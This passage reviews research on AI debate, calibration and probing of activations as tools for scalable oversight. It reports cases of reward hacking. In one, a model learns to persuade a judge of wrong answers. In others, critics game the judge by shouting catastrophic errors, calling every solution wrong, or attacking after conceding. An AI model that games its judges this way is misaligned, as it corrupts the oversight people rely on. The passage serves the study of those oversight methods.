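Judging a scientific hypothesis from several experiments is closer to an estimator's job. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 published results and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis in biology was true. Half of the hypotheses were true, so a model that always said 50 per cent would get a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three times in four, but neither beat 0.25 by a significant margin. The probabilities they stated were usually too low.

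Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model on tens of thousands of these questions. The best version, which outputs a number directly instead of writing it in words, scored 0.177 and ranked true hypotheses above false ones 82 per cent of the time.

These results count against the last step of the ELK argument, which assumes that no available reward would make a model report its credence. Such a reward exists for claims that someone can settle. But the models in these studies weren't defending or attacking long arguments, where a flaw could be hard to find.

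### Unfamiliar questions

On the six tests outside its training data, the model in *Beyond Binary Rewards* had a calibration error of 21 points, about half the original model's but seven times its own error on familiar questions. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports smoother transfer. Its model, trained with the logarithmic score on events that had already happened, also improved on 293 questions written by other people, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus.

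Forecasting results can overstate a model's ability, though. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that resolved questions may appear in a model's pretraining data, and recommends testing on questions that were still open during training. Even those questions are eventually answered, but researchers can't measure accuracy on claims that will never be resolved, so they have to infer it from tests on new subjects.

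Igoe and colleagues ran such a test by training a model on two fields of biology and testing it on the third. Depending on the test field, the model kept between 26 and 70 per cent of the performance it reached after training on all three, as measured by the Brier score. Its overall level of confidence remained appropriate, but it lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true.

In a prover-estimator debate, an estimator like that could withstand a prover that knew no more than it did, but not one that knew which subclaim was false. So even if Bob is well calibrated on an unfamiliar subject, he still needs to know what Alice knows.

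A judge who wanted to detect obfuscation directly from stated credences might have to tell 99.9 per cent confidence from 99.999 per cent, which takes far more precision than these models have shown. When Igoe and colleagues collected 13,056 probabilities from each model, the models that wrote them in words used fewer than 100 different values. A calibration error of 3 points is about 30 times larger than a doubt of 0.1 per cent. That error is an average over all confidence levels and might be smaller near certainty, but this would need to be tested.

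Prover-estimator debate doesn't need such exact credences, but Bob's estimates have to agree with one another. Igoe and colleagues found that models changed their probabilities more than the evidence justified, and that the order of the evidence affected their conclusions. Because Alice writes the subclaims, she could arrange them to exploit both weaknesses. Training reduced the overreaction, and a version that stated its probabilities in words came closest to updating by the right amount.

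Pfau argued in 2025 that, judging by current models, language models would continue to generalise usefully from checkable questions to less checkable ones. He saw the practical question as how much it would take to make this generalisation more reliable through debate. The biology results support part of that view, but the range from 26 to 70 per cent suggests that the answer will vary greatly by subject.

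### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe their work as the first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate from start to finish. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The main claim in each debate was that a particular answer was correct, and the estimator could read the passage. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge at the last step. They checked each leaf several times, and Guan and Hou used the majority verdict.

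Most of the experiments used two copies of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, one as the estimator and one as the prover. In each training round, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to improve its Brier score against the judge's rulings. Every fifth round, they used reinforcement learning to increase the prover's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They ran up to 100 rounds.

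The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent and did not clearly improve, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was usually negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, even though the larger one was trained for 120 rounds over four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator gave a probability of about 50 per cent at every level.

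Guan and Hou's explanation is that a game may reward honesty once both players respond well to each other, but small updates to a network may never bring the players to that point. In their account, incoherent subclaims made the judge's rulings noisy, so the estimator learned little from them. The estimator's mistakes had no clear pattern, so the prover had little to learn from those mistakes.

They argue that this failure is structural and that scale alone would not fix it. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they also acknowledge that small models, limited hardware and noisy rulings probably contributed. A prover that barely moves from its starting point has failed to learn any strategy, rather than settled into a bad one.

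Guan and Hou's game also differs from the one in the theorems, where Bob's only aim is to avoid losing points to Alice. They trained their estimator directly on the judge's answers to the subclaims. They tested whether a small model could learn calibrated probabilities while its partner wrote confusing subclaims, and found that it couldn't.

The experiment does not settle whether a training reward can replace truthful reports of belief. It also couldn't show whether the protocol withstands obfuscation, because Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computation and did not measure hidden flaws. They recommend first making the judge's rulings reliable, then training the estimator alone until its score improves, and only then letting the two models compete. Tests with deep arguments and hidden flaws would come last.

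### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Other teams have trained debaters that don't state probabilities. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment with a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. One copy of the model, Alice, solved a competition mathematics problem, and another, Bob, criticised her solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether her answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

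When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, because she was learning to convince the judge of wrong answers (reward hacking). With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent without Bob, 74.7 per cent with him, and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the first and last figures.

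Only Alice's first answer matters after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare Bob to a lawyer who argues as hard as he can whether or not his case is good, and accept that he may lie. The judge doesn't have to learn what either debater believes. This is evidence against the claim that debate works only if the debaters report their beliefs truthfully, at least for problems whose solutions a judge can read in full.

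The researchers got this result after limiting Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run. In early runs without a limit, he filled his critiques with capital letters and claims of catastrophic errors, and he won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the limit may also prevent him from explaining a subtle flaw. In 150 words, a critic can point to a wrong line in a solution but can't take a judge through an argument with a thousand steps.

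In results from July 2026, another team saw its judge get worse. Kenton and colleagues compare these results with their own. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the harder questions from MATH, a set of school competition problems, with an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge. In one version the critic spoke once, and in the other the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again. Each turn had a limit of 768 tokens, or fewer than 600 words, and each training step used 512 debates.

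With the weaker judge, the accuracy of proposals rose in both versions, ending between the levels reached by training a proposer without a critic and by rewarding correct answers directly. But in the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution wrong. Sometimes it agreed that a solution was correct and then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

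The proposer kept improving anyway, perhaps because a correct solution still had a better chance than a wrong one. The curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers called them "signs-of-life". According to Kenton and colleagues, the model could already solve most of these problems before training, so the other team had to restrict the model's private reasoning to leave room for improvement.

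Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a way to study such games with fewer resources. For each of 28 questions about programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles, its researchers sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. They then calculated which solutions would do best with the judge as they selected more strongly for winning. On the programming and proof questions, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest sometimes favoured wrong ones, and adding a critic reduced this problem. Selecting the most persuasive critiques gave no further measurable benefit.

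This finding weakens the case for training the critic, but only for mistakes that an ordinary critic can find. Arcadia's researchers suggest that their questions may have been too easy for a better critic to make a difference. They hope to study protocols that split problems into subclaims. Neither their experiment nor the two training experiments on mathematics split problems this way, and in all three, both debaters could examine the whole solution.

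### Reading beliefs from activations

The ELK argument also assumes that nobody can check a debater's beliefs from outside. Researchers have tried to check a network's beliefs with probes, which are small classifiers that read its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). If a probe could show that Bob considers Alice's conclusion false, the judge wouldn't have to rely on his word.

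In an early test, reported in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob" (these names don't refer to the two debaters). In the addition task, for example, a model with "Bob" in its prompt would accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so it would call 23 + 45 = 78 true.

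Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts with "Alice", applied them to prompts with "Bob", and measured how well they separated true statements from false ones. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap in this measure between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75 per cent when the new questions were harder than those the probe was trained on. Probes on the network's middle layers often picked up the right answer when the model gave the wrong one.

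This was encouraging because the probes in these experiments mostly followed the correct answer, when they could have learned to follow the model's answer instead. The two answers are the same on the "Alice" prompts used for training, so the training data can't determine which one a probe will follow on other prompts. The same problem arises in distinguishing a direct translator from a human simulator.

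The setting was also favourable. Mallen and colleagues changed the models only slightly to make them err, which may have left their knowledge of the right answer easy to find. The questions were short, and the researchers knew the answers. A model that had learned a false belief or used concepts people lack would be a harder case.

More recent work compares probes with the confidence that models state. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast about a news event would turn out to be correct. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained for forecasting, and two general-purpose models from the GLM family. In the table, ranking is how often a randomly chosen correct forecast received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 per cent is chance:

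| Model | Ranking, stated confidence | Ranking, probe | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 75.8 per cent | 75.6 per cent | 9 points | 4 points |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 66.9 per cent | 76.8 per cent | 29 points | 5 points |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 69.1 per cent | 78.3 per cent | 26 points | 10 points |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe was no better than the model's own statements at telling correct forecasts from wrong ones. It only corrected how confident those statements were. When the model stated 93 per cent, for example, it was right 70 per cent of the time. The model exaggerated its confidence, but there was little sign that it was concealing which forecasts it had got right.

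The evidence of unstated knowledge is stronger for the GLM models, because the probes also ranked their forecasts better. Some of that advantage came from cases where the model's reasoning had already revealed its answer or probability. When Sarfati and colleagues excluded those cases, the advantage remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air but was no longer statistically reliable for GLM-4.7-Flash.

Even a reliable probe may not reveal what the model believes. Sarfati and colleagues trained theirs on forecasts whose outcomes they knew, so the probe may have learned to combine signals that the model never combines into an estimate. This might not matter to a judge if the probe is accurate. But if nobody knows the outcomes, people have to train the probe on easier questions and hope it also works on the harder ones, as they do with the SmartVault's reporter.

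Rewards for accurate confidence may narrow the gap between what a model states and what a probe can find. In a separate test on mathematics problems, Sarfati and colleagues compared a model before and after training that included such rewards. Before training, the probe was 14 percentage points better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones than the best measure of confidence that didn't use a probe. After training, its lead was 6 points, and the model's stated confidence, after rescaling, was slightly better calibrated than the probe.

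Sarfati and colleagues also removed one news article at a time from the forecaster's prompt. In 460 cases, this changed its stated probability by more than 5 points, but in 107 of them the written reasoning didn't change beyond the usual variation. The probe usually still shifted in the same direction as the forecast. Irving suggests that trainers could let Bob see Alice's reasoning so that he knows what she knows. Her reasoning may likewise leave out the evidence that moved her, so Bob might also need access to her activations.

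Reading a model's belief about a conclusion doesn't require finding the hidden flaw in the argument, so a good probe could help with an obfuscated argument of any length. The published tests don't yet show this, because they used short questions and forecasts based on a handful of articles. A suitable test would give a model an argument that RSA-2048 is prime, along with the result of a primality test, and check whether a probe still classified the conclusion as false.

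### Experiments too weak to detect obfuscation

Irving complained in 2025 that the oversight experiments since the original debate paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" of obfuscated arguments, and that as a result researchers had done too little empirical work on the details. Barnes agreed, and wanted well-trained human judges who engaged deeply with each debate and a demanding standard, such as getting the right answer with very high reliability.

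Many experiments test only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Barnes pointed out that this requires many examples, so each one has to be shallow and use few resources. Irving said that a high standard was one thing that set Barnes's experiments apart from some later ones.

In the DeepMind experiments, debate improved peak accuracy by about 2 percentage points, but Alice still got a quarter of the problems wrong. If obfuscated arguments affected one question in a hundred, they could lower accuracy by at most 1 point, which would be hard to notice from the average alone. A user who relied on the model for a few important decisions might still care a great deal about that one question.

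Earlier experiments also used tasks in which flaws were easy to expose. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports gains on questions about a passage of text, where an opponent can quote the line that contradicts a false claim. On a separate issue, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that earlier comparisons between debate and consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, were incorrect because judge accuracy is a suitable measure for debates in which both sides speak at once but not for consultancy.

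Pfau proposed questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. These would make debate harder, but because the answers can be checked in the textbook, researchers could count how often an honest debater wins. This would help show how many true answers have stable arguments that debaters can find.

Pfau's questions alone would not test an argument whose flaw neither debater can locate. Factoring could provide that test, because researchers can generate numbers whose factors only they know. They could train an estimator on arguments about some of these numbers, check whether provers can exploit it on others, and measure exactly how much a lying prover gains.
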